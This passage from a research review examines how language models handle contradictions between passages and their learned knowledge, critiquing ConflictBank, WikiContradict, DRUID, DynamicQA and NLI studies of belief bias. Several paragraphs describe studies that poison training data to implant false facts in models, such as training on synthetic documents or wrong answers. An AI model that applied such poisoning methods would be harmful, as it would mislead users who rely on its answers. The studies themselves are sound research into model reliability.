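The temporal and semantic versions are further still from a contradiction. For the temporal version, *ConflictBank* pairs the fact that Elon Musk is the CEO of Tesla with the claim "Elon Musk is the CEO of Google in 2035". Su and colleagues chose future dates so that the claims would not clash with anything newer models had learned. But if a model has no knowledge of 2035, the passage doesn't contradict anything it remembers, and both statements could be true. In the semantic version, the passage is about a different person with the same name. If someone reads that a writer called Anne Hathaway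 won a Hugo and is then asked which award Anne Hathaway received, the Hugo is the right answer.

### One passage, or one on each side

Su and colleagues tested twelve open models from 2023 and 2024, ranging from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. They chose models from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 families. They counted a fact as known if the model chose the right answer both with no passage and with the original passage. They then measured the memorisation ratio on those facts, both with an altered passage alone and with the altered and original passages together.

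With only the altered passage, the models nearly always chose its answer. No ratio was above 50%, and outside the Gemma family none was above 10%. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the ratio was 9.45% on misinformation, 7.77% on temporal claims and 3.73% on semantic ones. (The text of the paper presents these three figures as results with two passages, where it also reports that every model scored above 50%. They match the single-passage chart, and the published version repeats the mistake.)

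*ConflictBank* interprets the low semantic ratios as a sign that claims close to a model's knowledge cause "more confusion" than plain errors. A simpler explanation is that the passage is about a writer, so a model that answers "Hugo Award" has probably understood whom the question is about. A writer winning a prize for fiction is also more believable than an actress doing so. Either way, the lower ratio doesn't show that the model gave up a belief more easily. The temporal ratios need less explaining because they differ little from those for misinformation.

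When the models saw both passages, in random order, the average ratios over the three versions were much higher:

| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 76.5% (2B) | 70.1% (7B) |
| Llama 2 | 77.0% (7B) | 65.5% (70B) |
| Llama 3 | 75.0% (8B) | 68.3% (70B) |
| Qwen1.5 | 77.3% (0.5B) | 60.2% (72B) |

Su and colleagues conclude from the table that larger models are more susceptible to conflicting knowledge. But the larger models also came closer to 50%, so they could equally be described as more balanced. Longpre and colleagues found the reverse trend in T5, where larger readers relied more on memory. The setups are too different for one result to refute the other, since Longpre's readers were given a single edited passage, while these models also had a passage supporting the original answer.

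The order of the passages mattered far more than model size. The largest Llama 2 model had a ratio of 92.8% when the original passage came last, nearest the question, and 39.0% when the altered passage came last. The model usually chose whichever answer it had read about last, and the 65.5% in the table is roughly the average of the two ratios. The gap between the two orders was 21 points for the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model and between 31 and 37 points for the largest Llama 3 and Qwen models.

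A later paper, *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found the opposite preference when it asked seven models to summarise conflicting documents and estimated how much each document contributed to the summary. The first document contributed the most, with a share of 69% when an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model summarised texts about people or things with the same name. The bias towards early or late passages may well depend on the task, since writing a balanced summary is different from choosing a lettered answer.

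Su and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 200 items. With one passage, its ratios were 5.4% for misinformation, 5.55% for temporal conflicts and 2.86% for semantic conflicts. With two passages, they were 74.07%, 67.74% and 78.26%, respectively. Su and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has its lowest ratio on semantic conflicts, but with two passages that ratio was the highest. This pattern makes sense if the model's answer depends on identifying who the question is about. A single passage about the writer leaves only one candidate, whereas two passages leave a choice between her and a famous actress. The sample is too small to be sure, because with at most 200 questions the gap between 5.4% and 2.86% amounts to about five answers.

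### Making the question specific

An experiment near the end of *ConflictBank* provides the best evidence about the temporal and semantic items. The models again saw both passages, but the researchers added a year to the temporal questions and a description of the subject to the semantic ones. For example, they might ask which award "the American writer Anne Hathaway" received, rather than just "Anne Hathaway". The memorisation ratio fell from 67.6% to 8.3% for the largest Llama 3 model, from 64.5% to 9.1% for the largest Llama 2, from 59.1% to 11.0% for the largest Qwen, and from 70.3% to 30.9% for the 7-billion-parameter Gemma.

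Su and colleagues take this to mean that models are more likely to trust external knowledge when a text is specific and detailed. However, both passages were external, and only the question had become more specific. The extra words also changed the right answer. Once the question is about the writer, "Primetime Emmy Award" is wrong, but it is still scored as reliance on memory. The models' ratios had been high on the original wording because the question was ambiguous about which Hathaway and which year, and the models mostly chose the better-known reading.

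A model could produce the same drop by matching words, since "writer" or "2033" would appear in the altered passage and probably not in the original. The experiment can't rule this out, but it does show that a single ratio for temporal and semantic items reflects both how much a model relies on a text and how it interprets an incomplete question.

### What four options leave out

The multiple-choice format makes half a million questions easy to score. The researchers take whichever of "(A)", "(B)", "(C)" and "(D)" the model gives the highest probability, so it doesn't have to write an answer. In the published example, the options are the original answer, the replacement, an unrelated award and "uncertain", although the main text describes two unrelated options and no "uncertain". None of them allows the best answer to a semantic item, which is that the actress won an Emmy and a writer of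 the same name won a Hugo. The prompt doesn't help much either, because in it the researchers instruct the model to use both the evidence and its own knowledge.

Because each question has four options, a model can also pass the test for knowing a fact by guessing. Suppose a model knows 20 answers out of 100 and guesses evenly on the other 80. It will get about 20 of those right, so about half of its 40 "known" facts will be guesses. Asking again with the original passage removes few of them, because that passage contains the answer. As in Xie's data, these guesses are not beliefs, so the single-passage ratios may overstate how readily the models abandon what they have learned. The problem is probably worst for the smallest models, which know the fewest facts.

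### Contradictions in the training data

All these experiments put the contradiction in the prompt. Su and colleagues also put it in the training data, which could give a model the inconsistent knowledge described earlier as intra-memory conflict. They made four copies of each of three models and continued pretraining each copy on a different mix of original and altered passages. Every copy trained on 1.06 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and they drew the altered passages at random from the three versions. The table gives the share of questions on which each copy then chose the original answer with no passage in the prompt.

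| Original to altered passages | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen1.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 54.4% | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| 2:1 | 36.5% | 36.4% | 66.7% |
| 1:1 | 34.2% | 31.7% | 65.4% |
| 2:3 | 32.7% | 29.8% | 61.0% |

For Llama and Mistral, most of the damage came with the first third of altered text, and adding more made only a modest difference. The text of *ConflictBank* names one model as "Llama2-7B" and gives its decline at the 2:1 mix as 41.5%, but the chart and the description of the setup both name Llama3-8B, for which the decline works out at about 33%. The figure given for Mistral, 37.6%, is correct. Both errors appear in the preprint and the published version.

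The design also fixes the total amount of text, so a copy trained on more altered passages is trained on fewer original ones. Some of the decline could therefore come from less exposure to the right answer. *Where Knowledge Collides* uses a cleaner comparison. It trains one copy of a model on invented biographies, 1,000 of which have a second version that disagrees on one detail, such as the person's university. It trains another copy on the same set without the second versions, so both copies are trained on the first versions.

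The *ConflictBank* results also don't show how often the trained models chose the replacement, so it is unclear what they answered when they stopped giving the original answer. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) measured this by training Qwen2.5 models on 52 facts with a single accepted answer, such as the year World War I ended, and varying the share of training texts that gave a false one. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when a tenth of the texts were false, 27–33% when half were, and over 55% when nine tenths or more were. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models were mostly replacing one answer with another rather than becoming unsure.

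Models can also learn a false fact thoroughly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model on 40,000 generated documents describing a world where one false claim was true. The model often defended the claim over several turns of argument and used it in related tasks. It was much less consistent about claims that contradicted basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text about it. ConflictBank's passages range from believable to absurd, so averaging results across them would hide this kind of difference.

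Scoring by option probabilities may miss some of the effect. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The model then made the same kind of errors when it wrote its own answers to new questions, but its probabilities still favoured the true answer when it had to choose from a list. The result may not carry over directly to ConflictBank, because the training texts were answers rather than articles. But a model that still picks the right option in a ConflictBank question could have started to state the wrong one in conversation.

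### Conflicts in training and in the prompt

The altered training text did little to stop the models from using a correct passage. With the original passage in the prompt, all twelve trained copies chose the original answer at least 93.8% of the time, and most did so more than 99% of the time. Su and colleagues suggest that retrieval could therefore make up for contradictions in the training data. That would depend on retrieval finding the correct document, because the same models also follow false ones.

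To see how the two kinds of conflict combine, the researchers gave the four trained copies of Qwen1.5-4B an altered passage and counted how often they chose the replacement. They conclude that a model with conflicting knowledge relies more on the text in front of it. The differences are small:

| Original to altered passages in training | Altered passage alone | Both passages, random order | Both passages, altered one last |
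|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 97.5% | 41.8% | 77.5% |
| 2:1 | 98.4% | 43.8% | 82.1% |
| 1:1 | 98.5% | 43.0% | 80.7% |
| 2:3 | 98.2% | 43.2% | 80.5% |

The first column had almost no room for an increase. The clearest change is in the last column, where the share rose by 4.6 points at the 2:1 mix and then slipped back as the altered training text increased. If conflicting knowledge made the model rely on the prompt, one would expect a steadier rise. The altered training text had also affected Qwen1.5-4B less than the other models, so it was a poor choice for this test. The same experiment on Mistral would have been more informative.

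### How later work has used the dataset

Some later papers repeat ConflictBank's conclusions without mentioning these problems. *MillStone* (2025) reports that models are more sensitive to temporal and semantic conflicts, and describes them as claims whose dates or logic don't make sense. Su and colleagues didn't make them that way, and the semantic passages in particular can be coherent. *CoVer* (2026) turns the question-answer pairs into 1,659,351 items for checking claims, three for each original question, and treats the altered passages as conflicting evidence. But a passage about someone else with the same name doesn't refute a claim about the actress, so a fact-checking system could be marked wrong for a correct answer.

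*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* criticises ConflictBank for swapping a name and leaving the surrounding text unchanged. That describes Longpre's edited passages, but Llama wrote ConflictBank's from scratch around the new name. The paper's repair of ConflictBank's temporal items is more useful. It adds an explicit date to every statement, and two people then check each answer, because a date can change which answer is right. On the resulting set, which also includes items from another source, GPT-5 answered 68.0% of questions correctly and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model 19.5%. These scores measure accuracy, so they can't be compared with memorisation ratios, but they suggest that using dates correctly was still difficult for a strong model in 2025.

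It remains unsettled whether facts that change over time are easier or harder to override than fixed ones. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) repeated two studies that had reached opposite conclusions and reproduced both results under their original conditions. Neither result held when it swapped their datasets and scoring methods or tested models of other sizes.

Not all models readily follow a lone passage, either. Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, call ConflictBank the largest benchmark of its kind but object that it reduces conflicts to a choice between two facts. They tested models that take images as well as text, with one piece of conflicting evidence in the prompt. GPT-4o mini kept its original answer 66% of the time and adopted the new one 27%. Some of this is expected, because many of their items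 pair a picture with the wrong name, such as the Empire State Building labelled as the Eiffel Tower, and the picture supports the original answer. On facts about a person or thing, such as a birth year, the gap was smaller, at 54% to 43%. That is still far more resistance than GPT-4o showed to ConflictBank's passages.

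## Contradictions taken from real documents

Language models wrote the contradicting passages for both ConflictBank and Xie's study, so the results may partly reflect how those models write. In 2024, several groups began collecting contradictions from Wikipedia, fact-checking sites and search engines instead.

Collected documents are more realistic. They contain hedges and digressions, and often mention a wrong answer alongside the right one. But researchers can't control what differs between them. When Longpre and colleagues replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", they could trace a changed answer to that one edit. Two web pages that disagree about a date also differ in length, style and source, and any of these could have influenced the model.

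### Finding documents that disagree

When Wikipedia's editors notice that an article contradicts itself or another article, they can add a warning tag. For *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) checked 261 of these tags and found only 130 valid. From those they made 253 test items, each with two lightly edited passages, a question, and the answer from each passage. Working through one tag took about half an hour. In one item, the passages disagree about whether two or three monks know the recipe for Chartreuse. In 36% of items the contradiction is implicit. For example, one passage gives the number of people who survived the sinking of the Lusitania, while the other gives only the 1,959 aboard and the 1,195 who died, so a reader has to subtract to see the conflict.

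*Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) uses conflicts that arise from shared names. Its dataset, WhoQA, groups Wikipedia articles about people or things with the same name and asks about a property they all have. The question "What is George Washington's occupation?" comes with passages about the president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. The dataset has 5,152 questions, with an average of 3.25 different answers each. As with ConflictBank's semantic items, the passages don't really contradict each other, so a reply is scored as correct only if it includes every answer.

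In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) collected up to ten Google results for each of 1,510 questions labelled unambiguous in an earlier dataset. Crowd workers found more than one answer in the results for about 25% of the questions. For example, the results for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album included dates in both 2003 and 2011. The 25% is a rough estimate, since only one worker judged each question and two answers counted as a conflict even if both could be true.

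Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) also used Google results for ConflictingQA, but they chose contentious questions, on which sources are likely to disagree. Their dataset therefore can't show how common conflicts are, and is better suited to studying which features of a text persuade a model.

Fact-checking sites supply claims that people have actually made. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) introduces DRUID, a dataset built from 1,329 claims from seven such sites. It pairs each claim with up to five pieces of evidence, one from the fact-checkers' summary and the rest from Google and Bing. Crowd workers judged whether each piece was relevant and whether it supported or refuted the claim.

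### When two real passages disagree

Hou and colleagues count a reply as correct only if it gives both passages' answers and makes clear that they conflict. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, on 48 items. When simply asked the question, the models answered correctly in only 2–10% of cases. They usually gave one passage's answer and ignored the other's. Telling the models to consider contradictions raised Llama's score from 10.4% to 43.8%, but GPT-4's only from 6.3% to 10.4%. Most of Llama's gain came from explicit contradictions, on which it reached 60.0%, compared with 17.6% on implicit ones.

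GPT-4 seemed to do much better when the researchers simply asked whether the passages contradicted each other, finding the contradiction about 88% of the time. But when they edited the passages to remove the contradictions and asked again, GPT-4 confirmed that the passages agreed in only 44% of cases and made up a conflict in the rest. Much of the 88% may therefore reflect a tendency to report conflicts whether or not there are any, which the real passages alone would not have revealed.

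In WhoQA, all eleven models answered at least 91.8% of questions correctly when given one passage at a time. When they were given all the passages together with no warning about conflicts, accuracy ranged from 9.9% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model to 83.8% for Llama 3 70B. Some of the failures are debatable, because a reasonable request for clarification scores zero. For each model, Pham and colleagues read up to 100 replies that contained none of the correct answers. GPT-3.5 had declined to answer in 99% of its replies in this set, often asking which of several people with the same name the user meant.

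### Correcting a wrong answer

In most of the earlier tests, the model's memory was right and the passage was wrong. People who use retrieval usually hope for the reverse, a correct document that fills a gap or corrects an error in the model's knowledge. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues tested this case in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*.

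The researchers used six question-answering collections, including Natural Questions and NewsQA, in which each question comes with a document that contains the answer. They first asked the questions without the documents and dropped those that the model answered correctly. They then used a natural language inference (NLI) model to remove wrong answers that the document did not contradict, such as answers that were too broad. For Llama 2 7B, this left 6,916 of the 12,836 Natural Questions items. Finally, they asked the remaining questions again with the unaltered document in the prompt.

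The models rarely kept their old answers. On average over the six collections, Llama 2 7B repeated its wrong answer 1.6% of the time, gave the document's answer 77.0% of the time, and otherwise gave some other answer. Its memorisation ratio was therefore about 2%. Mixtral, a larger open model, kept its old answer in 2.2% of cases, and GPT-3.5 did so in 3.5%. Counting all the "other" answers as failures would overstate the problem. The researchers read 100 of Mixtral's on Natural Questions and found that 42 had the wrong format and 23 were correct.

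Kortukov and colleagues contrast these figures with the much higher ones that Longpre and colleagues reported. They attribute the difference to their use of real documents, but their models were also newer, and their prompts included an instruction to use the context. They also accepted answers worded differently from the reference. When they required an exact match and skipped the filtering, Llama 2 7B appeared to keep its old answer on Natural Questions 7.3% of the time instead of 1.4%.

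The choice of questions probably matters most. As in Xie's data, many of the wrong closed-book answers were probably guesses, which should be easy to correct. The study is therefore good evidence that a correct document usually corrects a wrong answer, but much weaker evidence about falsehoods that a model learned thoroughly.

### When the document also mentions the old answer

Among the few failures, Kortukov and colleagues noticed a pattern in which the model kept its closed-book answer when the document also mentioned that answer. For example, the model's closed-book answer to who was the main performer at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show was Beyoncé. The document says that Coldplay headlined the show but also names Beyoncé as a guest, and the model kept its answer. Entity substitution would have hidden this pattern because it removes every mention of the original answer.

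For Llama 2 7B, the old answer appeared in 5–28% of the documents, depending on the collection, but in 32–88% of those where the model failed to update. Its presence raised the probability of keeping the old answer by 4–11 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and by 2–21 points for GPT-3.5. Kortukov and colleagues call this interference of a model's old answer with its reading "parametric bias".

Another possible explanation is that a document that mentions Beyoncé as a performer at the same show is harder to read correctly, whatever the model believed beforehand. To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed the documents in two ways. First, they masked the old answer wherever it appeared. Llama 2 7B then kept that answer less often, by at most 1.6 points, but its share of correct answers hardly changed. The model had mostly switched to a different wrong answer, so poor reading was probably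 part of the problem.

They also added the old answer after the document, labelled "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, this raised the share of old answers from 1.4% to 12.5% for Llama 2 7B and from 2.0% to 7.9% for Llama 2 70B. A person would have ignored the addition. But a model might copy any plausible name placed just before the question, so a stronger test would compare this effect with that of adding a wrong answer the model had not given.

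Whatever the cause, real documents often contain a model's wrong answer. Pages about things that change often include their history, so an article on the US presidency names former presidents as well as the current one. Kortukov and colleagues checked web pages that answer questions about changing facts and found that 23–33% of them contained the answer a model had given without seeing the page. Between 44% and 62% of those answers were wrong, so roughly 10–21% of the pages contained a wrong answer from the model's memory. A retrieval system would need these same pages to correct outdated knowledge.

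All of this assumes that retrieval has found a document with the right answer. Real search results are much less reliable.

### Written evidence and retrieved evidence

Hagström and colleagues compared DRUID with two synthetic datasets, CounterFact and Xie's ConflictQA. CounterFact uses templates to produce single-sentence contradictions, such as a false statement about someone's citizenship. The researchers converted all three datasets to the same task, in which a model reads a claim and some evidence and answers "True", "False" or "None".

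About half of the retrieved evidence had no clear stance or was not enough to settle the claim, whereas synthetic evidence always settles it. Retrieved evidence was also longer and contained more hedging.

Hagström and colleagues overstate how rarely retrieved text conflicts with a model's memory. In DRUID, 58% of the supporting evidence contradicted Llama 3.1 8B's closed-book verdict, as did 97% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact and 71% of the refuting evidence in ConflictQA. The overall rate in DRUID must be below 58% if half the evidence takes no clear side. The rate in everyday searches could be lower still, because fact-checkers choose disputed claims.

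To measure how much the evidence affected a model, the researchers defined a score called ACU, for accumulated context usage. Let *p* be the probability of one of the three answers without the evidence and *p′* its probability with the evidence. They scale the change by the largest change possible in that direction:

- if the probability rises, Δ = (*p′* − *p*) / (1 − *p*);
- if it falls, Δ = (*p′* − *p*) / *p*.

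ACU is the average of the three values of Δ, after reversing the sign for the two answers that the evidence does not support. Suppose the evidence refutes a claim, and the probability of "False" rises from 0.4 to 0.7, "True" falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and "None" stays at 0.1. With signs reversed where needed, the three values are 0.5, 0.6 and 0, so ACU is about 0.37. The maximum is 1. A negative score means that the model moved away from what the evidence supports, which the researchers call context repulsion.

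On the synthetic datasets, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B used supporting evidence much more than refuting evidence, and refuting evidence often produced repulsion. On DRUID, repulsion was rare and supporting evidence had a smaller effect. The synthetic results may partly come from how the datasets were made. A Llama 2 model generated ConflictQA's claims and language models wrote evidence for them, so the supporting texts may have suited the tested models unusually well. CounterFact's sentences were so odd that both models gave them very low probabilities.

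This is good evidence that synthetic tests can exaggerate how strongly models resist a text, but the study covers only two fairly small models and one task.

### Facts that change

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *DYNAMICQA* that models more readily accepted altered passages about static facts than about changeable ones, according to Augenstein's summary of the result. A model that could tell which facts are likely to change would have reason to do almost the opposite, because a passage naming a new prime minister is easier to believe than one giving somebody a new birthplace.

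The researchers used the number of edits to a fact's Wikidata entry as a sign of how often the fact changes. They counted facts with no edits as static and those with more than one as temporal. For disputable facts, they looked for pairs of Wikipedia edits in which one editor had undone another's change. Only the disputable items contain contradictions that people wrote. For the static and temporal items, they took a real Wikipedia passage and replaced the answer with a similar entity, so those items are still a form of entity substitution.

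The models saw both the original passages and the altered ones. Llama 2 7B gave the passage's answer for 85% of static items and 66% of temporal ones. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that retrieval will work least well for the facts that most need updating. However, the model repeated the answer it had given without a passage in only 6.2% of static cases and 9.4% of temporal ones, which explains about 3 points of the 19-point gap. In most of the other failures, its answer matched neither the passage nor its earlier answer, which could mean that the temporal items were just harder to read or to score.

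The number of edits is also a poor guide to whether a fact changes. The reproduction study *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) points out that DynamicQA uses the same kinds of questions for both groups. A film's director doesn't change after release, but DynamicQA counts the fact as temporal if editors have corrected the entry a few times.

Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *When Facts Change*. They say that tests of changing facts built on Wikidata favour famous subjects, whose facts are easy to memorise. That doesn't fit DynamicQA well, because most of its subjects are obscure. Dey and colleagues found that, without a passage, Llama 2 7B could answer only 23% of DynamicQA's static questions and 18% of its temporal ones, so for most items the model had little correct knowledge for the passage to contradict.

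In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) had instead sorted facts by type of relation, and found changeable facts easier to update. Dey and colleagues applied DynamicQA's main measure, the coherent persuasion score, to both datasets. A higher score means the passage shifted the model's answers more. MuLan originally used only short prompts beginning "Imagine that", so Dey and colleagues had a language model write passages for it.

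| Model | DynamicQA, static | DynamicQA, temporal | MuLan, static | MuLan, changeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.86 | 6.61 | 5.95 | 7.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.84 | 5.66 | 4.31 | 5.94 |
| Qwen2 7B | 3.94 | 3.38 | 4.39 | 4.90 |

The order reverses between the datasets even with the same models and the same score. MuLan's finding held up under both methods of measurement, while MuLan's method gave mixed results on DynamicQA. MuLan's way of identifying changeable facts is also more convincing. DynamicQA's result therefore seems to reflect its particular items more than a general rule about changing facts.

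In another paper called *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) tested more directly whether models use a fact's changeability as a cue. Their benchmark, WikiRecentChanges, contains stable facts and facts that recently changed in Wikidata, whereas ConflictBank's temporal claims are invented future events. The models often mentioned the passage of time when a fact had changed and almost never when it was stable, so they could tell the two apart. But this rarely affected their final answers. For instance, a model might write that a company could have a new chief executive and then still name the old one.

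Prompting the models to consider whether a fact could change made them mention change more often but did not make their answers more accurate. Smaller models usually failed to detect the conflict, while larger ones detected it but did not answer accordingly. An evaluation that gave credit for sensible reasoning would miss the larger models' failure.

### How far synthetic results carry over

The broadest result from generated passages, that a model usually accepts a single coherent passage contradicting its answer, also holds for real documents. ChatGPT's memorisation ratio was 3.7% with two of Xie's generated passages, and GPT-3.5's was about 4% with Kortukov's real documents. The questions differed, so the close match is partly luck. But both ratios are far below those that Longpre and colleagues found with edited passages, which are therefore a poor guide to how often a current system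 will ignore a document.

Results about particular features of a text are less consistent. In ConflictQA, word overlap with the claim was the strongest predictor of how much a model used supporting evidence, but it predicted little in DRUID. References to outside sources had little effect in either dataset, which agrees with Wan and colleagues' findings. No single feature predicted much in DRUID, although models relied more on refuting evidence from fact-checking sites. Articles on these sites tend to be direct and assertive, and Hagström and colleagues suggest that several such features work together. Because their results are correlations, researchers still need controlled edits to establish which features matter.

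The effect of passage order may not carry over to real documents either. Changing the order shifted ConflictBank's ratios by more than 50 points for one model, but results changed little when Hou and colleagues swapped the passages in WikiContradict. However, models could give both answers in WikiContradict, while ConflictBank required them to choose one.

Liu and colleagues tried a training method that other researchers had designed for edited passages, in which a model learns to identify "perturbed" passages and ignore them. When they used it to train Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, on their search results, accuracy on questions with conflicting results was 38.2%, compared with 44.4% after ordinary training. They suggest that the method fails because real conflicts don't look like edited ones. But the trained model also did slightly worse on a separate test in which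 half the passages were edited, so this difference can't be the whole explanation.

Training Phi-3 to explain its answers worked better. It raised accuracy by about 3 points on real conflicts and by 3.5 points when half the passages were edited. It also added about 3 points when no passages were edited, so the model probably became better at answering questions in general rather than at resolving conflicts.

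## Inference problems with premises that are false in the world

When a document contradicts what a model has learned, the model may be right to keep its own answer, because the document could be wrong. Inference problems avoid this difficulty because the model judges only whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, not whether either is true. A problem with a false premise therefore still has one correct answer.

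Natural language inference (NLI), the task behind the filters in Xie's study and ConflictBank, has three labels. A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. It contradicts the hypothesis if they can't both be true. Otherwise the pair is neutral.

A model could do well on many such problems without using the premise at all. If it accepts hypotheses that are true in the world and rejects false ones, it will be right whenever truth and entailment happen to agree. To catch this, experimenters change the premise. The hypothesis is still as true or false as before, so a model that judges by truth will give the same answer. Here is one problem about penguins in four versions:

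| Premise | Hypothesis | True in the world? | Entailed? | Model that judges by truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All birds lay eggs, and penguins are birds | Penguins lay eggs | Yes | Yes | Right |
| Some birds lay eggs, and penguins are birds | Penguins lay eggs | Yes | No | Wrong |
| All birds can fly, and penguins are birds | Penguins can fly | No | Yes | Wrong |
| Some birds can fly, and penguins are birds | Penguins can fly | No | No | Right |

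Such a model scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of all four versions, but 100% on a test with only the first and last. The third version needs at least one false premise, because true premises never entail a false conclusion.

People make the same mistake, which psychologists call belief bias. In language models, researchers often call it the "content effect". *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), which presents a system built for a competition on logical arguments, describes it as the influence of believability on a model's judgements. A model with a content effect of zero judges only by logical form.

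### Small edits that change the right answer

Besides using world knowledge, a model can answer without the premise by using patterns in the wording of the hypothesis. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained a small model on only the hypotheses from SNLI, a large NLI dataset. It chose the right label 69% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. This is partly because of how people wrote the sentences. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" appear in many of SNLI's contradictions but almost never in its entailments, so a model can label a hypothesis about a sleeping cat a contradiction without seeing the premise.

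Kaushik and his co-authors dealt with this by having people revise SNLI pairs. For each pair, the editors kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise twice, once for each of the other two labels. They then did the same with the hypothesis, keeping the original premise. For example, "A man naps on a bench" entails the hypothesis "The man is asleep", "A man jogs past a bench" contradicts it, and "A man is on a bench" leaves it open.

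Each pair then has five versions, three of which share a hypothesis but have different labels. A model given only the hypothesis can label only one of those three correctly, so it can't score above 60% on the full set. When the researchers retrained their hypothesis-only model on the original and revised pairs together, its accuracy fell to 44%.

However, the editing leaves its own traces. In a companion set of film reviews, Google's language model BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones with 77.3% accuracy. The revised pairs also proved more useful for testing than for training, as a follow-up study reports in its title, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020).

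Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that the experts who create a dataset also edit its test items. The experts first list the skills the dataset should test. They then pick items from the test set and make small changes to each, which usually change the right answer. An item and its edited versions form a contrast set. In one example, a sentence describes two similar chow dogs face to face in a photograph. Changing "two" to "three" or "chow dogs" to "cats" makes the sentence false.

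The editors work without looking at any model's answers, so that the edits don't target one model's weaknesses. For many datasets, about a week of one person's work produced roughly 1,000 edited items. Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets, mostly outside NLI, and found that the models of the time scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals.

They also define a stricter score, contrast consistency, which counts a set as correct only if the model answers every item in it correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each item right would get all of a four-item set right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so consistency can be low even when accuracy is fairly high. Failing a set shows that a model is using the wrong rule somewhere near the original item, but because nobody can write every possible edit, a model could pass and still be using a wrong rule.

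### Hypotheses that a model remembers

Neither method was designed to separate what a model remembers from what it infers. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) separated the two by first asking LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without giving a premise. They took an answer of "true" as a sign that the model remembered the claim from its training text. They call the tendency to accept such hypotheses regardless of the premise attestation bias.

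In the first experiment, each premise was replaced with an unrelated one about the same people or things. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas". "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail it, although the hypothesis is still true. The models wrongly answered "entailment" about twice as often when they had called the hypothesis true as when they had not (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). A manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis by accident. These cases could explain the doubling only if they were concentrated among the hypotheses the models had called true.

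The second experiment kept the logic and changed the names. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment survives any replacement for India and rice. The researchers tried placeholders ("location X exports tons of food Y"), rarely mentioned names ("Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies") and frequently mentioned ones ("Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith"). The table shows the share of real entailments that each model accepted:

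| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Rare names | Frequent names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 68.4% | 66.9% | 63.8% | 53.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.3% | 75.7% | 66.5% | 55.3% |
| PaLM-540B | 76.2% | 50.8% | 58.7% | 52.4% |

The oddness of the new sentences could explain some of the decline, but it wouldn't explain why frequent names lowered performance more than rare ones in all three models. McKenna and colleagues suggest that names act as an index to what a model has memorised, so a model trained on more text about Helsinki would do worse on a new inference about Helsinki.

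To measure the overall effect, they split the original problems by whether relying on memory would give the right label. It would for "Google bought YouTube", which entails "Google owns YouTube", but not for "Apple bought Samsung", which entails "Apple owns Samsung" by the same logic. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when memory gave the right label and 10.8 when it gave the wrong one. LLaMA's score fell from 65.5 to 8.1, and PaLM's from 79.1 to 31.5. Telling the models to ignore memorized information made little difference.

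The models also used word frequency as a shortcut, in addition to memory. When placeholders replaced the names, they were still 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false entailment if the premise used a rarer expression than the hypothesis. This shortcut often gives the right answer because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific word like "sprint" entails a general one like "run".

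### Edited statements about clinical trials

A 2024 competition applied controlled edits to medical text, where models have less remembered knowledge to rely on. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024) describe its dataset, NLI4CT-P, in *SemEval-2024 Task 2*. The premises come from reports of 1,000 breast cancer trials. A system reads part of a report and labels a statement about it as entailed or contradicted. The organisers edited the statements but not the premises. ChatGPT wrote most of the edits, and people corrected them.

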